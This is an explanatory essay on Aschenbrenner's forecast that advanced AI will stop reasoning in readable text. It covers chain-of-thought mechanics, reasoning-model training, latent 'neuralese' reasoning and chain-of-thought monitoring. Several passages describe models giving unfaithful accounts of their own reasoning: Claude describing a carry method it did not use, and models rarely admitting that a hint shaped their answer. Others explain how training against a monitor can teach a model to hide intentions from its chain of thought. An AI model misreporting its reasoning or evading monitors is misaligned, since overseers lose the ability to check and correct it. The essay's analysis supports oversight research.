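# Aschenbrenner's prediction in Situational Awareness that efficient AI will stop reasoning in readable text

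## How language models reason in written text

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI systems would at first reason in English text that people can check, and that far more capable successors would almost certainly reason in internal states that nobody can read. He expected this shift because he considered text an inefficient medium for reasoning. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how writing text helps a model reason.

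### One forward pass

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates that list in two steps. The first, called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the second processes the result at each position separately. The resulting list is the token's hidden state, or internal state, at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs another forward pass.

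If the vocabulary holds 408 as a single token, a model that answers 12 × 34 immediately has one forward pass to compute it. Unless it has memorised the product, it has to form partial results in its lower layers, keep them in hidden states and combine them by the last layer, and a reader sees only "408".

The calculation inside such a pass can differ from the arithmetic taught in school. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other finding its exact last digit, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

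A model that writes its steps spreads the work over several passes. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) write out 12 × 34 as 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the running sum, 408. Once the model has written 48, that number is part of its input, and later passes don't have to work it out again. At the end, the model only has to add two numbers it has already written. The text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is called a chain of thought.

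### What the writing adds

Within a forward pass, each layer computes its hidden states from the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones, and never from a layer above. If the top layers compute an intermediate result such as 48, the bottom layers can use it only if the model writes "48", which then enters the next pass at the first layer. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the chain of thought a form of working memory. By writing down intermediate results, a model can spread a calculation too long for one pass over hundreds of passes.

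A language model that answers without writing out its reasoning can carry out only as many dependent steps, each needing the result of the one before, as its layers allow. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute. T can grow with the problem, even though developers fix the number of layers when they design the model.

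That theorem is about what some transformer could do, and leaves open what any particular trained model does with its chain. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on several tasks, one of which amounts to applying a long list of reshufflings to five cards and stating the final order. Each reshuffling acts on the result of the previous one. Models that wrote down the current order as they went solved lists of every length tested, from 8 items to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the written steps just before the answer. Models without a chain could solve only short lists, though extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

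He and colleagues then tested reasoning models that anyone can download, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Erasing the models' chains of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. A finished chain often states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer along with the working, which makes the card task cleaner evidence. The proofs in the same paper require only that the tokens carry the calculation, so they hold whether or not a human could read the chain.

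Splitting a problem up helps only if each piece fits into a pass. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a very small model working out 983 × 43 wrote correct partial products, then had to add them all in one step, and produced 43,992. (The answer is 42,269.)

A model can have enough layers for a calculation and still fail because it has not learned the method. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on questions and answers alone to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1% right. A twelve-layer model did no better. They then gave a two-layer model the written steps at the start of training and removed a few more in each round until none remained. That model got every product right. It had learned to store partial products in its hidden states and retrieve them when needed. Written steps can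 thus teach a model the method, and a model can sometimes learn to do internally a calculation that it once had to write out.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff attribute most of the capability gains in large models since GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) to written reasoning, and much less to improvements in what models can do in a single pass (*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

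### Training that rewards the answer

*Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, when models mostly wrote out their steps because a user asked them to or because they had seen worked examples. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first public reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. A reasoning model is one specifically trained to produce long chains of thought. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%, and o1's score kept improving the longer it wrote.

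OpenAI gave few details of the training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave many, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and its first experiment, a model called R1-Zero, shows the method almost bare. Training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate a vast amount of human text. For each question, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with a set of tests, the model writes 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought and then an answer. A program checks the answers and assigns rewards. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

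score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, and the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely, including every token of the chain of thought. DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this with 32 questions in each. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew much longer, although nobody had told it to write more.

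Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the right final result, whatever reasoning led to it. The reward doesn't depend on whether that reasoning is readable. Apart from correct answers, DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for formatting, mainly for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The algorithm also included a small penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, which should slow changes in its language. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 rounds, so the model could still move gradually away from its original language.

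People can read most chains of thought mainly because models learn to imitate human writing before their reasoning training. Models that have learned this continue to use words roughly as humans do, a tendency that Korbak and colleagues call a natural language prior. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, judge that reasoning training has so far shaped chains of thought less than this earlier imitation has. They add that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training significantly.

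If a developer directly rewards reasoning that is readable or looks decent, the model learns to write whatever scores well, and a bad intention can disappear from the text while still influencing the answer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has tried to follow a rule of not supervising the reasoning process, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. This rule is partly a safety measure, but it also leaves the language of the reasoning free to drift away from readable text.

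### Legible, faithful, monitorable

"Readable" covers several properties that can come apart.

A chain of thought is legible if a human reader can understand its text. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's chains were often hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. Switching languages is a mild failure of legibility, since a bilingual reader could presumably still follow much of the text.

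A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic compared two problems in its work on Claude. When the task required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out the intermediate steps, and the researchers found internal activity that matched them. When it required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it inside the model. Both texts were easy to read. Most researchers cannot look inside a model in this way, so they test faithfulness through its behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for example, measures how much better a second model predicts the first model's answer to a slightly altered question when it can read the first model's chain of thought.

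Monitorability is how well a person or another model can tell what an AI system is doing, here by reading its chain of thought. It depends on the reader as well as the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a jury of three OpenAI models graded another model's reasoning about security flaws in code. In one case, the reasoning blamed a memory error on null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language. All three models accepted the analysis, even though they had the code, the final answer and a reference answer as well as the reasoning. A human expert rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same marker, so the supposed error cannot arise that way. Over 59 such cases, the jury gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, while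 always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Two human graders agreed with each other moderately well on the same cases, so much of the error came from this particular jury.

When OpenAI announced o1, it said that monitoring a model's chain of thought is valuable if the chain of thought is "faithful and legible". Aschenbrenner had asked for the same two properties three months earlier.

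### Three routes to unreadable reasoning

When the reward depends only on the answer, a model's chain of thought can drift away from ordinary language without penalty, and the drift may help the model if the new usage is shorter or works better. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from before reasoning models in which language models trained with outcome-based rewards moved away from legible English. The reasoning is still written out in this case, and a reader might recover some of it with effort.

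Hidden states can also replace the text. An ordinary model reduces its last hidden state to one token and feeds that token back in. A developer can build a model that skips the token and feeds the hidden state back to the first layer. This keeps the loop that makes long calculations possible, but the loop now carries a list of numbers, so a monitor has no text to read.

A model may also need to write less. As a single forward pass becomes more capable, a problem that once took a page of working may take a line, or nothing. What the model does write can still be good English, but it contains less of the reasoning, and a monitor may have no way to tell that some is missing. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought partly because its models have become much smarter "even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

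Aschenbrenner describes two ways models could stop reasoning in readable text. Their written reasoning could drift away from readable language, or hidden states could replace it. He makes the efficiency argument for hidden states, and presents drift as a possible side effect of how developers use reinforcement learning. He does not mention a third possibility, that a model may need to write less, which requires neither a new architecture nor a new language.

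## What Situational Awareness says about chains of thought

Aschenbrenner spent about a year working with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. According to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of university lecture slides, the company dismissed him over an allegation that he had leaked sensitive documents. His own account is that he had sent the board a memo about the company's security, and Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that OpenAI has not commented publicly on the details. Two months after his dismissal, he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which is 165 pages long according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He then based an investment strategy on its forecasts, and by October 2025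 he had a $1.5 billion hedge fund, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

Much of the series is about computing power, electricity, security and competition with China. Aschenbrenner discusses readable reasoning mainly in short asides in one chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*.

### From readable to unreadable in a year

That chapter starts with a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of making models behave. People rate what a model does, and training reinforces the behaviour they rate well. This works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a security backdoor.

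He expects the method to stop working during what he calls the intelligence explosion, when AI systems would do AI research themselves and advance from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, perhaps in less than a year. By AGI he means roughly human-level AI that can do the work of an AI researcher, and by superintelligence he means vastly superhuman AI. A decade's worth of research would be done in that year, so he expects the systems at the end of it to have totally different architectures and training methods.

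Aschenbrenner gives readable reasoning as an example of what people could lose during the intelligence explosion. He thinks developers "may well" reach human-level AI, or something a little beyond it, with models that reason in English tokens, and people could then catch a model that was scheming against them. But he writes that "surely there's something much better that does all of this thinking via internal states", so the model at the end of the explosion "will almost certainly not think out loud", and its reasoning will be completely uninterpretable.

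Aschenbrenner made this prediction a little more cautiously in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that reasoning in text was "very likely not the most efficient way to do it", and that there was "probably some way to have a recurrent architecture with all internal states". A recurrent architecture feeds hidden states, instead of tokens, back into the model. He again placed the change away from readable text at the end of the explosion year. He also guessed that a model would first learn to think in English from human text, and that further training would then lengthen its chains of thought. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero in roughly that way.

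### Reading the thoughts of the first AGIs

A few pages later in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner surveys research that might let people trust the first AGIs. Part of it is interpretability, which means trying to understand what goes on inside a model. He thinks reverse-engineering a whole superhuman network may be as hopeless as reverse-engineering the human brain. He is more optimistic about methods that look for one kind of information, such as a "lie detector" that picks up the internal pattern a model shows when it lies. The simplest approach is to read the chain of thought.

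Aschenbrenner thinks it is "quite plausible" that developers will reach AGI with models that think out loud. People could then read the AGI's internal monologue and detect the worst failures fairly easily. He repeats his long-term forecast in the same passage, writing that he would be "very surprised if superintelligence still used English-chain-of-thought" instead of "some sort of recurrent internal states".

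Under this plan, people would have to use readable reasoning while it lasts to check that the first AGIs are trustworthy. Those AGIs would then work out how to align successors whose reasoning nobody can read. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) compares the plan to a dangerous game of telephone, since each generation of AI has to help align the next.

### Drift and the red line

Aschenbrenner writes that early chains of thought "may simply drift from understandable English to unintelligible model-speak", depending on how developers use reinforcement learning. He also asks how to keep them faithful, because researchers had already found models making up justifications for answers they had reached in some other way.

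Aschenbrenner recommended that developers measure the legibility and faithfulness of chains of thought and use "simple hacks" to preserve both for longer. He called this approach "criminally underrated". His best guess was that it "could go quite far", though he conceded that it would fail in some scenarios.

Aschenbrenner says little about what the hacks would be, beyond "simple constraints". The obvious one, rewarding readable reasoning directly, can teach a model to hide its intentions. He recognises this danger elsewhere in the chapter, where he advises developers not to train models against their own monitoring systems, in case the models learn to evade them.

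Aschenbrenner also suggests a possible "red line" that "model reasoning (chain of thoughts) always has to remain legible and faithful". He supports it with a remark by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that people should unplug the computers once AI agents can talk to each other in a language humans can't understand.

A few pages later, Aschenbrenner softens this limit. He lists legible and faithful chains of thought among several training restrictions that developers should define in advance, keep for as long as they can during the intelligence explosion, and drop only "if absolutely necessary". He doesn't say who would decide that dropping them was necessary. The exception would change the behavior of a developer that had a more efficient design available and a rival close behind.

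### Separate claims, separate dates

Situational Awareness discusses chains of thought as part of a timetable for AI progress. Aschenbrenner thought it strikingly plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027, and expected billions of vastly superhuman AI agents by the end of the decade.

| Claim | Systems and date | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models reason in internal states that nobody can read | Systems at the end of the intelligence explosion, by about 2030 | "almost certainly" |
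| Models reason in readable English | The first AGIs, perhaps in 2027 | "quite plausible" |
| Written reasoning drifts into "model-speak" | Models that still write their reasoning down; no date | "may" |
| Simple measures keep the text legible and faithful for longer | The same models; no date | "best guess" |
| Developers should keep reasoning readable | Until they absolutely have to stop | A recommendation |

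Aschenbrenner's dates are less certain than they appear. Dubach quotes him as saying that he has a lot of uncertainty and often tells "the modal story" (the single most likely course of events) to be concrete.

Aschenbrenner was almost sure that the most advanced systems would reason in internal states, with no chain of thought at all, legible or not. He said only that chains of thought might drift away from readable text. A common summary of the essay, that illegible chains of thought will prevail, mistakenly presents this second prediction as the near-certain one.

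### The efficiency argument

Aschenbrenner's case for internal states takes up one sentence and leaves some of its steps unstated. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Text is not the most efficient medium for an AI system to reason in.
2. A much better way of reasoning exists, and it uses internal states.
3. Someone will find it before the intelligence explosion is over.
4. Developers will adopt it for their most capable systems.
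5. Nobody will be able to read the internal states.

Aschenbrenner's argument needs an alternative to text that is *much* more efficient, because a small gain would hardly persuade a developer to rebuild its models. It is hard to deny that text is less than perfectly efficient, but this doesn't show that such an alternative exists. Aschenbrenner introduces both claims with the word "surely". He doesn't calculate how much text wastes or present an experiment in which a model reasoning in internal states beats one that writes. Other researchers have made a technical case, which starts from the fact that a token carries much less information than a hidden state.

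Aschenbrenner also doesn't define "efficient". A new design could use less computation per answer, reply sooner or solve harder problems on the same hardware. A design that did all three could still cost far more to train.

He says more about why someone would find the better design. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that developers could run AI equivalent to perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon run it at more than ten times human speed. He puts current algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, so better methods get about three times as much out of the same hardware each year. Automated research might deliver five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, in a single year instead of the ten years it would take at the current pace.

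If a much better way of reasoning exists, a search on that scale would probably find it. But 100 million automated researchers would also find better ways to reason in text, so the size of the search alone doesn't favour internal states. Without an intelligence explosion, human researchers would have to find the design at their own pace, and he doesn't say when they would.

Aschenbrenner doesn't argue separately that developers would adopt the new design, but the superalignment chapter contains a reason to expect it. He pictures an international arms race with constant pressure to go faster, and complains that no AI company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. He told Patel that commercial labs racing each other can't hold back for even three months. But if developers followed his own advice and kept readable reasoning as a red line, they would turn down the better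 design, and his forecast would fail. He seems to expect them to keep to the line for the first AGIs and abandon it later. His forecast therefore depends partly on what people will choose under pressure, and not only on which design is more efficient.

Aschenbrenner gives the last premise the least attention. He goes from "not think out loud" to "completely uninterpretable" with only an "i.e." in between, although in the same chapter he calls himself "increasingly bullish" on tools that detect information in hidden states. His notes to *Situational Awareness* explain that such tools might fail on a superintelligence because it might think in concepts that people don't have, and because most of the tools either need someone who already knows the right answers or depend on luck to work where nobody does. Those are good reasons to worry, but they don't show that the reasoning would be completely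 unreadable.

"Almost certainly" is a strong claim for an argument with this many steps. If a much better medium exists, text is not the most efficient one, so the argument depends on four premises. If each has a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a chance of about 81%. For the conclusion to reach 95%, each premise would need a chance of nearly 99%. These figures all assume that the intelligence explosion happens.

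### What would count for and against each claim

The strongest evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast about internal states would be a leading developer moving its best model's reasoning into hidden states because the model then did better at the same cost. Small experiments are weaker evidence, though they would count for more if the advantage of hidden reasoning grew with model size. Hidden-state designs repeatedly losing to written reasoning at the same cost would count against the forecast, as would a vastly superhuman system that still reasoned in text. Models that reason in English in 2026 don't count against it, because he expected English at this stage. If the intelligence explosion never comes, nobody will be able to test the forecast as he stated it, but researchers can still test its efficiency premises on ordinary models.

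If AI switched to reasoning in internal states before AGI, that would support Aschenbrenner's efficiency argument, but people couldn't read the reasoning of the first AGIs. His forecast would be only slightly wrong, since he called readable AGIs no more than "quite plausible". The switch would be a bigger problem for his safety plan, which would lose one of its main tools when he wanted to use it.

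Drift is easier to study, because researchers can compare a model's chains of thought at different stages of training. Aschenbrenner's prediction gains support if the text gets harder to read while accuracy holds steady or rises, and loses support if the text stays readable through long training runs without any special measures. A few garbled examples would tell researchers little, since he said only that drift may happen and that it depends on the training. Comparing several training methods would tell them more.

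To succeed, the simple measures would have to keep a chain of thought legible and faithful through long training, with little loss of ability. They could fail obviously, by making the model much worse. They could also leave the text legible but no longer faithful, which is easy to miss because checking faithfulness takes an experiment.

The red line is advice, so evidence cannot prove it true or false. One can still ask whether developers have followed it and what they have given up by doing so.

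### Later statements and scorings

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have said anything further in public about the prediction since 2024, and the published gradings of his essay do not cover it. *Situational Awareness* (Edison, 2026), a scorecard named after the essay, rates three of his predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open (including AGI by 2027) and two as too early to grade (including the intelligence explosion). None of the eight is about readable reasoning, nor are the key findings of *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026). Edison suggests that such gaps probably arise because concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which biases any scorecard towards numerical predictions.

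Dubach comes closest to the subject, with figures on how often models mention using a hint that influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, and Dubach concludes that such results substantially weaken chains of thought as a monitoring tool. The results are a good reason not to take a chain of thought at face value. But Aschenbrenner had already listed faithfulness as an unsolved problem, and the results don't test the measures he proposed for improving it. They also have no bearing on whether internal states will replace text.

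Dubach also finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts were much more accurate when they extended a measurable trend, such as computing power or electricity use, than when they depended on political decisions. His forecast that AI will reason in internal states instead of readable text doesn't extend a measured trend and depends on developers' decisions, so his good record on hardware is little evidence for it.

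## Why written reasoning may waste computation

Other writers have since supplied the technical argument that Aschenbrenner left out. They argue that text carries too little information from one forward pass to the next and limits how far a calculation can go before the model has to write something down. They also argue that text makes the model commit to one option at a time and use computation on words that don't advance the reasoning. The proposed remedy is latent reasoning, in which hidden states, rather than written tokens, carry a multi-step calculation. Latent reasoning that replaces most or all of the written chain of thought is informally called neuralese.

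### What fits in a token

At the end of a forward pass, a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens picks one of them. A choice among N options conveys at most log2(N) bits, so a token carries at most

log2(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits

A large model's hidden state might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can hold 160,000 bits, about 9,000 times as much as a single token. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, makes the same calculation with a vocabulary of 100,000 (16.6 bits per token) and hidden states of several thousand numbers. It estimates that a model passing on hidden states could transmit "over 1,000 times more information".

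Both ratios overstate what a model loses by writing. The 160,000 bits are a capacity that a model needn't fill. If the next pass needs only the number 48, one token conveys it as well as ten thousand numbers would. The blog post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that tokens may sort hidden states into the categories that matter, so that the model discards only what it doesn't need. Starting each pass from a clean token may also free the early layers to specialise in basic processing. The post's author still finds it hard to believe that tokens standing for human "mouth noises" would be the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors.

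The hidden states also remain available after the model writes a token, because attention lets later passes read them. In a model with 100 layers, layer 61 can look up what layer 60 computed at every earlier token. Only the first 60 layers have to get that result from the text. The 17.6-bit limit therefore applies only to information passing from late layers back to early ones, and how much it matters depends on how often a calculation has to return to the early layers.

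### A thousand steps through a hundred layers

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and each layer of a 100-layer model can do one step. (Real models are about this deep. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large Chinese model from 2025, has 94 layers.) One pass covers 100 steps. The model then has to write down its intermediate result and start the next pass from there. If each intermediate result fits into one token, the calculation takes ten passes.

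A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, a technique known as recurrent depth. Ten loops through the 100 layers cover the 1,000 steps, and the model writes only the answer. But ten loops take 1,000 layer computations, the same number as ten passes, so looping saves no work.

Looping saves computation when the intermediate result is too big for one token. If the result takes 20 tokens to write down, the model needs 20 passes at each of nine stops and one more pass to finish, for a total of 181 passes, or 18,100 layer computations, against 1,000 with looping. This comparison somewhat overstates the waste, since the model could do other useful work during the passes it uses for writing. The waste depends on how much the model has to remember between stages, so it is small for a sum with one running total and large for a search that has to keep track of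 many possibilities.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, proved that a looped transformer can replace some written tokens with internal computation. They built on a known way to make a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing out its steps as tokens. Their looped version does L of those steps inside the model for each token it writes, so it writes L times fewer tokens and looks back over a stretch of text L times shorter. Zhou and Lu call the loop count "the exchange rate between the external trace and the internal computation". In their construction, the looping moves computation inside the model without reducing the total, so each token takes about L times as much computation to produce.

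The proof assumes that the right values are already in the model's memory, and it doesn't count the work of putting them there. It also leaves open whether training would ever produce such a model. Zhou and Lu suspect that training one gets difficult with many loops, because ordinary training shows a model which token to write but not what to do in the hidden steps in between.

### What a chain of thought can compute

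Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of such results for transformers by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that without a chain of thought, and with realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if some of their gates can take a majority vote. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC0. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), the problem of finding whether a route connects two points in a network is probably outside TC0.

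A transformer may still fail to learn a problem in TC0, as Bai and colleagues' models did with multiplication.

When the length of the chain of thought can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and roughly the ones that are practical to solve at all. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, transformers can solve only problems in TC0. Most theorists believe that PTIME is much larger than TC0, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved that the two differ.

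This weakens the case against text, because reasoning in hidden states that finishes in polynomial time also stays within PTIME. It can reach an answer in fewer steps, but it can't solve any problem that written reasoning couldn't solve in principle.

The number of steps a model saves by reasoning in hidden states instead of text depends on the structure of the problem. If a model has to work out the winner of every match in a knockout tournament with 1,024 players, there are 1,023 matches but only ten rounds, and the matches within a round don't depend on each other. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that the steps needed to solve problems of this kind can be proportional to the number of matches for a model reasoning in text, and to the number of rounds for a model reasoning in hidden states. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) summarises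 earlier proofs of a similar result for networks. To find out whether a route connects two of n points, a looped transformer needs a number of loops that grows only with log n, while a model with a chain of thought that short can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0. This is an advantage for the looped transformer only if TC0 excludes the route problem, as theorists believe it does.

Xu and Sato also trained small models. One task amounted to working out the combined effect of 64 reshufflings. A looped transformer scored 100% with 6 loops, while a model that wrote out its steps scored 0.8% with 16 steps and needed 32 to reach 100%. On arithmetic expressions, the looped transformer scored 99.4% with 4 loops, and the model that wrote out its steps scored 82.5% with 64 steps.

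Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation. Each loop in these models recomputes the hidden states for the entire input, while a written step computes them for one new token. Xu and Sato defend comparing loops with written steps by arguing that the two take about equally long, since modern chips can do the extra arithmetic in parallel. The hidden states also have to be wide enough to hold a whole round's results, so the model has to grow with the problem. These results support Aschenbrenner's prediction if by "efficient" he meant answering faster, but much less so if he meant using less computation.

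Xu and Sato found one kind of problem where reasoning in text does better. A model that writes can pick some of its tokens at random, so it can estimate how many solutions a puzzle has by trying many random cases and averaging. They define latent reasoning as having no randomness until the model produces its output. If another unproved assumption holds, there are counting problems that only the model that writes can handle. A developer could presumably remove this limitation by feeding random numbers into the hidden states.

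### One option at a time

When a model chooses a token, it also drops the alternatives. Suppose it is solving a maze and gives "left" a 55% probability and "right" 45%. It may write "left", and if that leads to a dead end, it has to write more tokens to backtrack. A hidden state could carry both options forward.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how this could be done. Their model gets a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which it can reach. Every point has its own vector, at right angles to all the others, so a sum of vectors can record a set of points without confusing them. Instead of writing tokens, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. This "continuous thought" has a simple form:

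thought after c steps = (sum of the vectors of all points within c links of the start) / √(number of those points)

Two layers are enough to produce the next thought from the current one. The first layer gathers the two ends of each link in one place. In the second, the current thought attends to every link that begins at a point already in the set and adds the point where that link ends. A clean-up step then removes small weights on points that don't belong and gives the remaining points equal weight. Each pass extends the search by one link in every direction at once. Once the search has gone far enough, the model picks whichever destination is in the sum.

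If no point in a network of 1,000 is more than ten links from the start, ten continuous thoughts are enough. The best known method for reasoning in text takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points, or roughly a million here. But Zhu and colleagues did not prove that text needs this many steps, and they list the question as an open problem. Their construction also needs wider hidden states as the number of possible points grows.

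They then trained two-layer models on small puzzles of this type. The model that used continuous thoughts was nearly always right, while the one that wrote out its steps was right about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A twelve-layer model that wrote out its steps reached 83%. The continuous thoughts did resemble a sum of reachable points, although the training examples had shown only the correct route.

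Large language models probably do not search like this. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fed QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, weighted mixtures of tokens in place of single tokens. Within a few layers, the model was treating each mixture almost exactly like its most likely token. Most mixtures also contained little besides that token. The average entropy of the weights was about a quarter of a bit, which means the model was usually almost certain what to write next. When it was less certain, the choice was often about a preposition or a punctuation mark.

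The same researchers took models that had already learned from ordinary text and trained them to use continuous thoughts on puzzles like Zhu and colleagues'. Deleting the thoughts afterwards lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, apparently because the models had learned to find the answer in a single pass. Only small models trained from scratch on the puzzles showed signs of holding several options at once. One with two layers scored 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that learning to predict text trains a model to settle on one token. If they are right, switching to hidden states won't automatically give the leading models parallel search, since they all begin by learning to predict text.

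### The cost of filler

A model runs a full forward pass for each token, whether the token is "408" or "the". Writing "Therefore, we can see that the total is 408" takes about ten passes, and only one of them adds a number. Andresen argues in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that the redundancy of English wastes tokens, each of which uses computing power and makes the user wait. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model trained to choose which parts of its reasoning to write out and which to do in hidden states. Numbers made up a much larger share of what it wrote than of an ordinary chain of thought.

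The potential saving looks far smaller than a thousandfold. According to *MUX* (2026), full written chains are 2.4 to 5.9 times as long as the compact budgets that continuous methods use. Even that range compares only length and leaves out each method's accuracy.

A model can still do useful computation while writing filler. The pass that writes "the" runs through every layer, and later passes can read its hidden states, so the model can use that pass to work ahead. A model can also drop filler and still reason in text: "12×34 = 48+360 = 408" is short, and anyone can check it. The computation spent on filler is therefore a good reason to expect chains of thought to become terser, and perhaps to drift from ordinary language, but a weak reason to expect reasoning to move into hidden states.

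### What text is good for

Writing a token stops small errors from building up. Suppose some noise in the final hidden state lowers the probability of "48" from 95% to 90%. If the model writes its likeliest token, it still writes "48", and the next pass starts from exactly 48. A model that feeds the hidden state forward passes on the noise as well. In an analysis by Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, the expected squared error after M steps is

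(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) × the squared error added by one step

Here L is the factor by which a step multiplies the difference between two hidden states. With L at 1.1, the mean squared error after fifty steps is about 66,000 times what a single step adds. With L at 0.9, it levels off at about 5 times. Latent reasoning can stay accurate over a long calculation if training keeps L below 1, but a step that shrinks noise is likely to shrink real differences too.

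Text protects reasoning only against noise too weak to change the token. Stronger noise puts a wrong number into the chain of thought, and a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will sometimes write an unlikely one.

A little written text may be enough to make reasoning in hidden states less sensitive to noise. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* added random noise to the hidden states of a model with about a billion parameters while it solved school mathematics problems. The paper's method, which writes some tokens along the way, lost less accuracy than one that reasoned entirely in hidden states.

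However, error correction is a strong argument for discrete symbols but a weaker one for English, because the symbols don't have to be words. Zhu and colleagues' clean-up operation removes noise without writing anything. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes converting hidden states into purpose-made discrete tokens, which also reduces the build-up of errors.

The best argument for reasoning in English is the training data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, and no comparable store of hidden states exists for a model to learn from. *13 Arguments* describes natural language as a strong local optimum, meaning that something better may exist but a model would need a lot of expensive retraining to reach it. In the discussion under *o1 is a bad idea*, a forum post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, one commenter points out that when such a model switches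 approaches, it relies heavily on what it learned from text to choose the next move. The commenter thinks mathematics could eventually be an exception, given enough training data.

This advantage may be shrinking. *13 Arguments* estimates that developers used to spend about 100 times as much computing power on pretraining, where models learn to imitate text, as on everything afterwards. For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, they seem to have spent about the same amount on each. A model loses less by reasoning in a medium other than text if it has learned more from rewards and less from human writing.

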